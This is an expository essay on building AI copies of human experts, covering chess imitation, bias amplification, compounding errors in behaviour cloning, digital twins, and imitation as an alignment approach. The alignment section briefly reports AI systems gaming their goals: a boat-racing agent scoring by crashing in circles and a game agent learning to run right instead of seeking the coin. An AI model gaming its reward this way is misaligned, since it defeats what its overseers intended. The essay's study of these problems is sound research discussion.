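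The need for variety may also explain why the third network did no better than its data. Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the players' moves were in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. The moves varied less as the rating cap rose, which left less disagreement for a vote to resolve. This explanation is plausible, but three networks are too few to establish it. None of them got much beyond 1500, so that may simply be the limit for a network of this size playing from a list of moves. Training a larger network on the same games would help separate the two explanations.

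Larger networks can learn to play better than that from human games. In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), a separate group, describe a system called Allie, which has about seven times as many parameters. They trained it on 91 million fast games, each labelled with both players' ratings, so that it could imitate a player of any chosen strength. Different versions of Allie played people on Lichess. One sampled its moves at temperature 1 and imitated a player with the same rating as its opponent. A greedy version always chose the move it considered most likely for a player rated 2500.

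| Opponents' rating | Performance rating when sampling | Performance rating when greedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1134 | 1799 |
| 2500 | 2136 | 2260 |

The 665-point gap against weak opponents does not isolate the effect of temperature, because one version was imitating much stronger players than the other. Against opponents rated 2500, both versions were imitating players of about that strength, so most of the 124-point gap probably comes from greedy play.

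Even so, the greedy version performed 240 points below the players it was imitating. Strong players calculate several moves ahead, and a network that only predicts their next move may not reproduce the results of that calculation. Adding a search through possible future moves raised Allie's performance against the same opponents to 2528. The search relied on predictions of who would win, which Allie had learned from game results, so this version had outcome data that a pure copy lacks.

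### What a crowd adds

A more controlled experiment shows how much the number of experts matters. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) created simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. In one condition, each expert knew 20% of the facts and had a fixed false belief about each remaining fact. The researchers drew these false beliefs separately for each expert. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on the experts' writing.

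With 100 experts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding, but its accuracy at temperature 1 stayed close to the experts' own 20%. On a typical question, about 20 experts give the right answer and the other 80 give wrong answers scattered over many names, so the right answer is the most common one even though most experts don't know it. A perfect copy of just one of these experts would be right about 20% of the time at any temperature, because that expert always repeats the same wrong answers.

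The result depends on the false beliefs being independent. If 30 of the 100 experts shared the same false belief, they would outnumber the 20 who knew the truth, and the greedy model would give that false answer every time. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that people who don't know a subject often share misconceptions about it.

A copy can also do well through *skill selection*, which depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of medical ones, and a doctor does the reverse. On an equal mix of questions, each scores 70%. But if each wrote 90% of the training answers in their own field, a copy that samples at temperature 1 will be right .90 × .90 + .10 × .50 = 86% of the time in both fields, which beats both experts overall. Proposition 1 doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when each expert supplies an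 equal share of the answers to every question.

In the researchers' tests of skill selection, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. The model could still reach high accuracy if there were enough experts and they kept closely to their own areas. A model trained on many experts may also combine facts that no single expert has together, which the researchers call *skill generalization*. If one expert knows who wrote a book and another knows where the writer was born, a model trained on both might work out the birthplace of the book's author. Voting among the experts could not produce that answer, because none of them knows it.

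### How a 3-point bias became 15 points

The doctor with two kinds of patient was an invented example, but *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the same effect in real people. Fifty participants saw each group of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether it looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

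The researchers trained a neural network on all 5,000 of these judgments and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. It classified 65% of them as more sad. They also trained the same network on three other sets of labels:

| Training labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels towards "sad" | Accuracy of network | Bias of network towards "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100% | 0 points | 96% | 1 point |
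| Correct answers, with 3% switched to "sad" | 97% | 3 points | 94% | 3 points |
| Participants' judgments | 63% | 3 points | 66% | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53% of them "sad" | 50% | 3 points | 50% | 50 points |

The network that learned from people was slightly more accurate than they were (66% against 63%) but five times as biased. Someone who checked only accuracy would have concluded that copying improved the judgments.

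The last row shows where the extra bias comes from. When the labels are random, the faces don't help predict them, so every group has a 53% chance of being labeled "sad". A network that guessed "sad" 53% of the time would match about 50% of the labels, but one that always answered "sad" would match 53%. Training the network to match as many labels as possible therefore turns a 3-point tendency toward "sad" into always answering "sad". People's judgments are less noisy than random labels, so the network enlarged their bias less. A network that learned the right probabilities and sampled from them would have kept the bias at about 3 points.

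Some of that bias was also temporary. Participants chose "more sad" 57% of the time in their first block but only 52% of the time after that. The network learned from all the blocks together, so it was partly copying a mistake that people had nearly stopped making. Rules fitted to the early rounds of the game that Remus's business students played had the same problem.

Next, the researchers tested whether the network's bias would spread back to people. A new group of 50 participants first judged faces without seeing the network's answers, and chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, in 300 further trials, they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change their mind. When the network disagreed with them, they switched 33% of the time. More importantly, their first answers shifted from 51% "more sad" in the first block with the network to 61% in the last, even though they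 gave these answers before seeing the network's answer for that group of faces.

The bias didn't grow in the same way when people learned only from people. In a parallel experiment, 50 participants saw the original judgments and then judged new faces. They chose "more sad" 55% of the time, not significantly more often than the original group. Another 50 then saw those participants' answers instead of a network's, and the rate at which theychose "more sad" hardly changed, from 50.6% to 51.5%.

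Both the content of the advice and its label seem to matter. Participants reached 55% in the last block both when the researchers presented the network's answers as another person's and when they presented people's answers as a network's. Participants who saw the network's answers and knew where they came from reached 61%.

People can learn good habits from a system in the same way. In another experiment, 120 participants estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points while they worked with an algorithm that always gave the correct answer. An algorithm whose answers were about 25 points too high made participants' estimates more biased. These algorithms followed fixed formulas and did not copy anyone.

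An organisation that keeps updating a copy of its experts would be training each new version on the judgments of people who had used the previous one. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network in this way. If the experts have picked up the copy's bias, the next version will learn from labels that are more biased than the original ones. To prevent this, the organisation could collect some judgments from experts who haven't seen the copy's answers and train only on those.

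### When one decision leads to the next

In the tasks so far, apart from chess, one decision did not affect the next case. A clinician's diagnosis of one patient doesn't change which patient comes next. But a driver's steering determines what the driver sees a second later. A small error by a copy can therefore lead to a situation the expert never demonstrated, where the copy is more likely to make another error. A careful driver hardly ever drifts onto the verge, so recordings of careful driving contain few examples of how to get back onto the road.

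Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose that a copy has a probability ε of going wrong at each step and that, in the worst case, it never recovers. An error at the first of $T$ steps spoils all $T$ of them, an error at the second spoils $T-1$, and so on. When errors are rare, the expected number of spoiled steps is about

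$$\varepsilon\,(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon T^2$$

Suppose each step has a 1% chance of error, and an error spoils that step and every later one. A 10-step task then has about half a spoiled step on average, and a 100-step task has about 37, compared with 1 if each error affected only its own step. A copy could therefore choose better than the expert in the situations she demonstrated and still do worse than her over a whole task.

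Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found that the loss need not grow this fast. They studied the standard way of training such networks, which maximises the probability of the expert's actual choices and usually applies the same network at every step. They derived an upper limit on the chance that the copy departs from the expert at any point in the task, rather than assuming an error rate per step. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this limit depends on the number of demonstrations and the network's complexity, but not on the task's length.

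If the copy has a 5% chance of departing from the expert during a task, it loses on average at most 5 steps of a 100-step task, or 50 of a 1,000-step task, even if a departure ruins the whole task. This limit on the loss grows in proportion to the task's length, not to its square. If only the final result counts, as in a game that is won or lost, the limit doesn't grow with length. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the copies did not fall further behind the experts as tasks got longer.

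Human experts with occasion noise don't always act the same way, so the number of demonstrations needed to imitate them can still grow with the square of the task's length in the worst case.

The network must also be able to represent the expert's policy, which it can't do if, for example, she responds to things it doesn't observe. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) dropped this requirement in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* and found that errors can again build up with length. Even if some setting of the network's parameters would come close to the expert, training it to predict one step at a time may find a much worse one, and the gap between the two can widen as the task gets longer.

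Tasks such as steering are harder still, because a copied steering angle is nearly always slightly off, whereas a copied chess move is often identical to the expert's. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that these small differences can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that would settle down on its own after a disturbance. The proof covers copies that respond smoothly to each situation and have at most a simple kind of randomness. In a simulation of one such system, copies that committed to several actions at a time did better than copies that chose one action at a time. The paper also proves that ordinary behaviour cloning can work well if the demonstrations cover a wide enough range of situations and the expert's own actions keep the system stable.

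Going back to the expert can widen that range. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a method for this, called DAgger, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Engineers let the copy act, ask the expert what she would have done in each situation it reached, add her answers to the training data and train the copy again. After several rounds, the data include the situations that the copy's errors lead to. If the expert could recover from those errors within a few steps, the copy's loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

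DAgger takes much more of the expert's time than recording her at work, and Foster and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, no method of this kind can do better in general than ordinary demonstrations. DAgger also treats the expert's answers as correct. A driver who always brakes too late will give late braking points for the new situations too, so each round of training will teach the copy to brake late in more places.

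## How much of one person current AI systems can copy

The hospital example assumed perfect copies of its experts, which nobody can build. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, distinguishes a system's competence (the quality of its work) from its *fidelity* to a particular person (how closely its judgments match theirs). It recommends measuring fidelity on new cases that the person has also judged. A system with high fidelity to a poor doctor will repeat that doctor's mistakes, so one that matches the doctor less closely may do better work.

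### The ceiling on fidelity

Even a perfect copy cannot predict a person's lapses, so its correlation with her ratings cannot exceed $\sqrt{r_{tt}}$, where $r_{tt}$ is the test-retest reliability of her ratings. For multiple-choice answers, researchers usually ask people the same questions twice and divide the copy's accuracy by how often people repeat their answers. If someone repeats 80% of her answers and a copy predicts 68% of her answers, the copy's *normalised accuracy* is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%.

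A perfect copy can score above 100% on this measure. Suppose a doctor admits 90% of patients with certain symptoms, and the other 10% are lapses. If she judges the same patients twice, her decisions will match .90² + .10² = 82% of the time. A copy that always predicts admission will be right 90% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 90/82, or 110%. The copy predicts her first decisions better than her second decisions do, because the second set contains new lapses.

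A more serious problem is that a copy can score well without capturing anything specific to the person. If most people give the same answer to a question, a system with no information about someone will usually predict their answer correctly.

### Copies built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and told it to answer questions as that person would. The main test was 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The copies matched 69% of participants' answers, while participants matched 81% of their own answers two weeks later. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalised accuracy of 85%. *Identity from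 the Outside* (2026) stresses that this 85% is not the share of answers the copies got right, and that it covers only questionnaires and similar tasks.

In a November 2026 revision, Park and colleagues repeated the test with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and added comparisons. The last column below shows how far each method closes the gap between giving the most common answer and matching the participants' own consistency.

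| Source of the predicted answer | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Language model given demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Language model given the interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Language model given the interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Smaller model further trained on participants' responses | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
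| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

A normalised accuracy of 87% therefore means that the model captured about half of what is predictable about a person beyond the most common answer. That is still a lot to learn from one conversation, though some of it is retrieval, since the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten. They gave the model a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten.

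The copies were much worse at predicting participants' choices in five economic games, which involved decisions such as how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, copies with both the interview and the survey answers missed participants' choices by an average of .29. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of .28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by .21. Their choices were therefore partly stable, but hours of self-description did not help the model predict them. A firm that wants to copy a professional thus has a reason to prefer records of past decisions to an interview about how the person decides.

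### Testing digital twins on new questions

Researchers often call a language model with detailed information about one person a *digital twin*. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset for building them, in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions about their personality, abilities and preferences, then answered 88 of them again. Twins that saw only a person's answers to other questions predicted the 88 answers with 72% accuracy. The participants' own consistency was 82%, so the twins' normalised accuracy was 88% (72/82). But the study gave partial credit for near misses, so random guessing scored 59%, a normalised accuracy of 72%.

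Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a news article or apply for a job. The twins answered the same questions.

| Information given to the language model | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None about the person | .734 | .08 |
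| Demographics only | .746 | .15 |
| All of the person's earlier answers | .748 | .20 |

Random answers had an accuracy of .629. Giving an AI system hundreds of a person's own answers made its predictions almost no more accurate than giving it 14 demographic facts, though it did help predict which people would give higher answers than others.

Lapses cannot explain a correlation as low as .20, because a perfect copy could reach .50 even if the answers had a reliability of only .25. The earlier answers may have contained little relevant information. Peng and colleagues trained a standard machine-learning model on up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, and the correlation between its predictions and other participants' answers stayed below .29.

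Park and colleagues report far higher correlations, partly because they correlate one person's answers with the copy's answers across questions, while Peng and colleagues correlate answers across people on one question. A copy that always predicts the average person's answers does well on the first measure because it correctly predicts which statements most people accept or reject, but it fails on the second because it gives everyone the same answer. In Park and colleagues' personality test, a model given only demographics reached a correlation of .73, although its average error was no smaller than if it had predicted the average score for everyone.

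The twins' answers also varied less from person to person than people's own answers did in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues conclude that the twins stay too close to the answers the language model would produce without personal information, but low variation alone doesn't prove this. Predictions that correlate only .20 with the answers are most accurate when they vary a fifth as much as the answers do, for the reason given in Murphy's analysis of forecasts. Low variation is a fault when the twins stand in for a population, because they will make people look more alike than they are.

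Copies given richer information about a person can move further from the generic answer. In Park and colleagues' revision, copies given interviews and survey answers agreed with the person they imitated on 73% of survey questions and with a model given no personal information on 64%. Copies given only demographics agreed with the person on 61% and with that model on 75%.

### Falling back on what most people do

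A system with little information about someone does best to assume that they resemble other people. *Partial pooling* is a compromise between a person's own record and the group average, which gives the personal record more weight as it grows. In the hospital example, stable differences between experts had a variance of 9 and occasion noise had a variance of 25. After seeing an expert judge $n$ patients of a certain kind, the best estimate of her usual judgment gives her own average a weight of

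$$w = \frac{9n}{9n + 25}$$

and gives the remaining weight to her colleagues' average.

In this example, three experts assess the same kind of patient. Anna estimates 6 days too many, while her colleagues are right. Ben is right, while his colleagues estimate 6 days too many. Carla and her colleagues all estimate 6 days too many. The table shows the average error of each expert's copy.

| Patients of this kind seen | Weight on the expert | Copy of Anna | Copy of Ben | Copy of Carla |
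|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 days | 6 days | 6 days |
| 1 | 26% | 1.6 days | 4.4 days | 6 days |
| 10 | 78% | 4.7 days | 1.3 days | 6 days |
| 100 | 97% | 5.8 days | 0.2 days | 6 days |

Copies made from little data lose most of Anna's mistake and most of Ben's insight but keep all of the shared error. If an expert's differences from her colleagues are mostly mistakes, an imprecise copy of her will therefore be more accurate than a precise one. But an imprecise copy of Ben is mostly a copy of his colleagues, which is a problem for a hospital that chose him because he sees what others miss.

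The personalised chess models that McIlroy-Young and colleagues built in 2022 needed about 5,000 games from a player before they improved on a general model. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, describe a system called Maia4All that needs about 20. They began with Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of typical players at 11 levels of strength. They then trained it further on very active players from every level, whom they call prototypes, and gave each a separate list of numbers to represent their style. For a new player, a second network finds the prototypes whose moves are most similar and averages their lists. The system then adjusts this average to fit the new player's games.

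With 20 games from a new player, Maia4All correctly predicted 53.2% of that player's later moves, compared with 51.5% for Maia-2. Averaging similar prototypes without then adjusting to the player's own moves gave 51.7%. Resemblance to known players was therefore a useful starting point, but most of the improvement over Maia-2 appeared only after the adjustment. With 500 games, accuracy was 53.7%.

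Tang and colleagues also tried adjusting the whole network to the new player instead of only the player's list of numbers. This made predictions slightly worse with 20 games (53.0% against 53.2%) and slightly better with 500 (54.0% against 53.7%). As in the hospital table, relying on what people have in common works better until there is enough data on one person.

They describe the improvement from 20 games as comparable to what the earlier method achieved with 5,000. The two studies used different players and general models, so the gains can't be compared exactly. We also don't know how close 53% is to the highest possible score, since players do not always repeat their own moves in the same position.

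### Fund managers and their trades

*Mimicking Finance* (Cohen, Lu and Nguyen, 2026) is the most informative recent study of working professionals. It used the holdings of 1,706 American mutual funds from 1990 to 2023, training neural networks on five years of a fund's trading and testing them on the next two. For each stock, the network used data on the stock, the economy and what similar funds were doing to predict whether the manager would buy more, sell some or leave the holding roughly unchanged in the next quarter.

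The networks predicted 71% of these decisions correctly, compared with 52% for always predicting the manager's most common decision. Long-serving managers were easier to predict, and those with more of their own money in the fund were harder.

Cohen and colleagues then found that the least predictable managers outperformed the most predictable ones by 0.79 percentage points over the following year. The stocks in which managers' trades were hardest to predict also outperformed those in which trades were easiest to predict, by an annualized 4.2 percentage points over the next quarter. Adjusting for known investment risks hardly changed either result.

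We would expect this pattern if the copies captured managers' routines and missed their best ideas. In the lens model, the managers' departures from the predicted trades would then have a positive $C$. But Reuter (2025), commenting on an earlier version in *Discussion of Mimicking Finance*, doubts that unpredictable trades reflect skill. For instance, when investors withdraw money, a manager has to sell whether or not it is a good time, which could make trading more predictable and reduce returns. Reuter also points out that a replacement for the manager would have to get the size and timing of trades right, and these are much harder to predict than their direction.

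The comparison between managers doesn't show whether any manager would beat their own copy. A predictable manager may do badly because their routine is bad, and then the copy would do badly too. To find out, researchers could simulate a fund that makes the copy's trades and compare its returns with the real fund's. They would first need a copy that predicts how much the manager will buy or sell.

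### Errors that come from the base model

A language-model copy of an expert is built on a *base model*, a general-purpose model that has already learned from a vast amount of text. Some of the copy's errors may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the expert or the difficulty of the task. A regression fitted to the expert's ratings doesn't have this source of error, because it learns only from those ratings.

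Toubia and colleagues asked people whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to prevent a flu with a 10% risk. About 45% of people refused, but only 4% of their AI twins did. When asked how many African countries belong to the United Nations, nearly 99% of the twins correctly answered 54, whether or not the people they imitated knew it. The base model's knowledge made the twins worse copies, though it would make them better advisers on questions like these.

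A copy can also express opinions that the person doesn't hold. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were more willing than the people they copied to accept hiring by algorithm, and rated targeted advertising as less intrusive. A copy of a recruiter could share this leaning towards algorithms even if the recruiter distrusts them.

Published research on human error may be another source of such biases. People tend to stick with the default option, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test the same thing. The twins were probably reproducing a published result rather than the habits of the people they represented.

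Yechiam and Tarabeih (*Mimicry Without Understanding*, 2026) tested how readily two language models, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, pick up biases from text describing them. They offered the models coin-toss bets with a possible gain of $6 and varying losses. They used the bets each model accepted to estimate how heavily it weighed losses relative to gains. A value of 1 means equal weight, and higher values mean *loss aversion*, which the researchers treat as a bias.

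| Text given to the model | GPT-4o | Loss aversion reported in the text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.09 | |
| Summary of a study finding weak loss aversion | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Summary of a study finding strong loss aversion | 1.79 | 1.96 |

GPT-4o became much more loss averse after receiving a text that described loss aversion as disproportionate. Qwen's loss aversion also rose, but only to 1.17. However, the models were instructed to answer using only the text provided, so they may have just been following that instruction. Another experiment avoided this problem by describing how people in an invented study had bet, then asking the models to make their own choices. Both models' choices shifted towards the reported behaviour, and by about as much for a study of 43 people as for one of 10,583.

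The models also draw wrong conclusions from people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models a case in which people chose 12 units of one currency over 11 units of another, with each unit worth the same. Anyone would take the larger sum, so the choice isn't evidence of which currency people like. Yet the models then favoured the currency that people had chosen.

These experiments put the information in the prompt, so they are only indirect evidence about what models absorb in training. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, the results suggest a risk in building a copy of someone from written material. If an investor's file includes a note that she sells winning shares too early and is trying to stop, the copy may sell early because of the note. A copy of a doctor might also show a bias that is well documented among doctors, even if this doctor has overcome it.

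An analyst can look for such errors by running the base model on the same cases without any information about the expert, as Peng and colleagues did. If the copy and the base model both make an error that the expert does not, the error probably came from the base model. Repeating the test with a different base model would help confirm this.

These errors matter most when an organisation combines several copies. A single base model does not reproduce the differences between experts. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that physicians often disagreed about what to do in a clinical case, while each language model gave nearly the same recommendation every time, even in the cases that divided the physicians most. Variety among copies therefore has to come from what the system learns about each expert. In the hospital example, the average of ten perfect copies had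 an expected squared error of 2.5. If all ten use a base model that adds 4 days to every estimate, averaging does not cancel that error, and the expected squared error rises to 2.5 + 16 = 18.5.

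## Imitating trusted experts as a way to align AI

Some AI safety researchers are interested in copying people for a reason other than accuracy. They want to *align* AI systems, which means getting them to act as the people responsible for them intend. Engineers often train a system by giving it a score to maximise, but a system can earn a high score in ways that nobody wanted. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the example of a boat-racing game in which a system found that it could score well by crashing round in circles, and so never finished the course. A copy of a trusted expert needs no such score. The argument for using one is short:

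1. A trusted expert's conduct is acceptable.
2. A copy acts as the expert would, without the lapses.
3. So the copy's conduct is at least as acceptable as the expert's.

Acceptable behavior is a lower standard than accurate judgment. A loan officer may misjudge one firm in five and still never forge a signature or empty an account, and a bank might care more that an AI copy of her shares her restraint than that it picks firms well. The argument for imitating trusted experts can therefore hold despite considerable evidence that copies repeat errors. It fails if copying removes the restraint, or if the copy will face situations it hasn't been tested in.

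### Copies that consult copies

Many important uses of AI call for better decisions than any available expert can make, and a copy that does only what an expert would do is little help with these. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, where he argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person lets us imitate that person but not do better.

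In his *amplification* proposals, Christiano tries to get more ability out of copies of an expert without requiring any copy to do something the expert wouldn't do. For example, an engineer who has to judge whether a bridge design is safe could split the question into ten smaller ones, give each to a copy of herself and combine the answers. Each copy can split its question in the same way. After three rounds of splitting, the engineer and 1,110 copies have contributed. If each spends an hour, the answer draws on more than a thousand hours of work, although nobody thinks for longer than an hour. Developers then train a new system to give directly the answers that the engineer and her copies reach together. The engineer gets copies of the new system as assistants, and the process repeats.

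Whether this preserves good judgment depends on the kind of errors she makes. Suppose she gets 10% of small yes-or-no questions wrong, and the bridge problem needs ten right answers. The table gives the chance that all ten are right.

| Her errors on small questions | One copy per question | Majority of three copies per question |
|---|---|---|
| All lapses, which the copies make independently | 35% | 75% |
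| All stable, so every copy makes the same ones | 35% | 35% |

More copies can outvote a lapse, but they can't outvote a blind spot that they all have.

Splitting the problem could still remove some stable errors. The pathologists in Einhorn's study rated the features of a biopsy well but combined their ratings badly. Experts like them might do much better if they were asked only about single features. But the engineer also decides how to split the problem. If she never thinks to ask about groundwater under the foundations, her copies won't either, and extra work on the other questions won't make up for the omission. Using copies of several different engineers would help with her personal blind spots, but not with errors the whole profession shares.

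### A copy that asks when it is unsure

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) offers the most rigorous support for the argument. Earlier guarantees for imitation assumed that the task restarts, as if a driving system got a new car after every crash. The paper's guarantee covers a system that gets no restarts, keeps learning while it acts, and can hand any decision back to the person it imitates.

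The imitator starts with a large set of candidate models of the expert and gives each a weight, which rises when the model predicts her choices well. At each step it considers only the leading models. For every possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any of them gives, and acts on its own with that probability. It uses whatever probability is left over to ask her:

$$\text{chance of asking} = 1 - \sum_{a} \min_{\pi} \pi(a)$$

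Here π(a) is the probability that one leading model gives to action *a*. For instance, the imitator might have two leading models of a doctor:

| | Send home | Admit | Scan | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 30% | 10% | |
| Second model | 20% | 70% | 10% | |
| Imitator | 20% | 30% | 10% | 40% |

As the doctor answers, the imitator gives the worse model less weight and eventually drops it. The remaining models then agree more, so the imitator queries the doctor less often.

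Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each recommendation she specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. The imitator began with about half a million candidate models of her. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, it asked for her help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients needed a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so she handled only about 4% of the recommendations herself.

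The safety guarantee comes from giving each action the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns it. As long as the true model of the expert is among them, the imitator acting on its own is never more likely than she is to take a given action. If she would never do something, the imitator won't do it either. Including the times the imitator asks her, an action's overall probability at each step is at most double what it would be if she acted alone. This factor compounds, so over 20 steps, a disaster that she would cause one time in a billion has a chance of at most about one in a thousand.

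Cohen and colleagues prove a different limit, which is tighter than repeated doubling when the task is extremely long but very loose in ordinary cases. With two possible actions, 100 steps, a starting weight of 10% on the true model and a typical setting for how many models to consider, their formula gives a limit below 1 only if the expert's chance of causing the event is less than about 10<sup>−74,000</sup>. In practice, the guarantee mainly covers things the expert would never do.

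The true model could also drop out of the leading group. With the same numbers, the chance of this is at most 1%, which is larger than the one in a thousand above. Engineers can lower this chance by having the imitator consider more models, but the imitator will then ask more questions.

The bigger problem, as Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, is that they assume one of the candidate models describes the expert exactly. A real set of models is unlikely to contain a complete description of a person. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible that a close approximation would behave safely if it rarely caused disasters itself, but they don't prove this.

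### What disappears along with the lapses

The guarantee is also hard to reconcile with the second premise. Cohen and colleagues' imitator tries to match the probability of each action the expert might take, including her lapses. A copy that always takes her most likely action removes the lapses, but only by taking some actions much more often than she would.

Copying only an expert's most likely action can matter a great deal over a series of decisions. For example, an official might have to approve a payment at each of 20 stages. At each stage, she has a 60% chance of approving it immediately and otherwise stops to investigate. She would let a payment through all 20 stages without a check only about once in 27,000 times, but a copy that always takes her most likely action would do so every time. The official looks inconsistent, but her unpredictable checks may be the reason people trust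 her with the payments.

An expert's inconsistency can be deliberate. The simulated travel agent varies her choices because many clients want variety. A client in the simulation quits when the recommendations fit some other pattern 100 times better than the one the client wants. If a client wants vegetarian options on two-thirds of nights, a copy that always made the agent's most likely choice would recommend them every night, and the client would quit within 12 recommendations.

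Experts can also be inconsistent because they change their minds. A judge who rates the same file differently on Friday than on Monday may be tired, or she may have noticed something she missed the first time. A model that averages the two ratings treats a correction the same way as a mistake caused by fatigue.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some evidence on whether reconsidering improves judgment. Ten AI safety researchers rated AI-written research proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Some disagreements were about which techniques would work, while others arose because someone had misread the text. Agreement with researchers outside the pair was 53% for all first ratings and 68% for revised ratings that the rater was strongly confident in.

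Across all levels of confidence, agreement was slightly lower after discussion, at 49%, so discussion alone did not produce that increase. Among strongly confident ratings, agreement rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 and 65 comparisons, chance could explain the difference. The results suggest that reconsidering helps when it leaves people sure of their answer. A copy trained only on first answers would have no examples of such reconsidering.

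### Situations the expert never faced

People trust a loan officer because of how she has done her job. She sees a few firms a day, her manager can overrule her, and customers can go to another bank. If a copy of her handles every loan in the country, it will face decisions that are hard to predict from her record, such as whether to cut off credit to a whole industry. The first premise then becomes a guess about how she would use far more power than she has ever had.

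The copy may also fail to act as she would. In a task with many steps, small errors can lead it into situations she never demonstrated. Even without such errors, it may learn the wrong rule, because several rules can fit the same demonstrations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall a system that engineers rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to run to the right instead of towards the coin. Training a system to imitate a human player on the same levels would raise the same problem, because every demonstration would show the player running right and reaching the coin.

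Having the imitator ask for help works well here if its leading models disagree. If one model predicts that the player follows the coin and another predicts that she runs right, the imitator would ask for help at the first level with the coin on the left. But if every model it considers predicts that she runs right, it won't ask.

### Why behaviour does not show which choices were mistakes

Engineers might try to avoid some of these problems by working out the expert's goals, then building a system that pursues them more competently than she does. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. It could in principle remove her stable errors as well as her lapses, but it has to identify which of her choices were errors.

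Christiano's essay shows that inferring what a person wants from her behaviour is hard even when every other part of the problem is easy. He imagines unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any possible series of observations. Even then, he considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what she wants wide open. Models are usually improved by making them predict better, but that doesn't help here because the table already predicts perfectly. Christiano calls the account of the person's mistakes "the main affair" because it determines which parts of her behaviour the system should drop.

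Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a *reward function*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which is how she turns what she wants into actions. The planner contains all her skill and biases. Any combination of the two that produces her actual behaviour is compatible with the evidence, and they prove that every reward function can be paired with some planner to produce that behaviour.

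Consider again the loan officer who is lenient towards firms over fifty years old, though old firms fail just as easily as new ones. These accounts of her can all predict exactly the same decisions:

| What she wants | How well she pursues it |
|---|---|
| Loans that get repaid | Well, except that she overrates old firms |
| Loans that get repaid, and support for old firms | Well |
| To make exactly the decisions she makes | Perfectly |
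| Loans that do not get repaid | Very badly, except with some old firms |

Unlike a copy, a system meant to improve on the expert has to choose between the two accounts, and it would treat old firms quite differently depending on which it chose.

The last two rows are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that we can't dismiss them by preferring simple explanations, as scientists normally do. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that predicts all her decisions can generate a full description of them, so it can't be much shorter than that description. The third row is nearly as short as possible, since it needs only the description and a line saying that she wants to do all of it. The fourth row takes a sensible explanation and reverses both the goal and the planner, which adds almost nothing to its length.

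They also argue that the sensible account is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of those people would have to say how strong this effect was for chocolate and for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and results about program length always depend somewhat on the programming language. But the silly accounts cause trouble as long as simplicity gives no good reason to reject them, even if they aren't the shortest.

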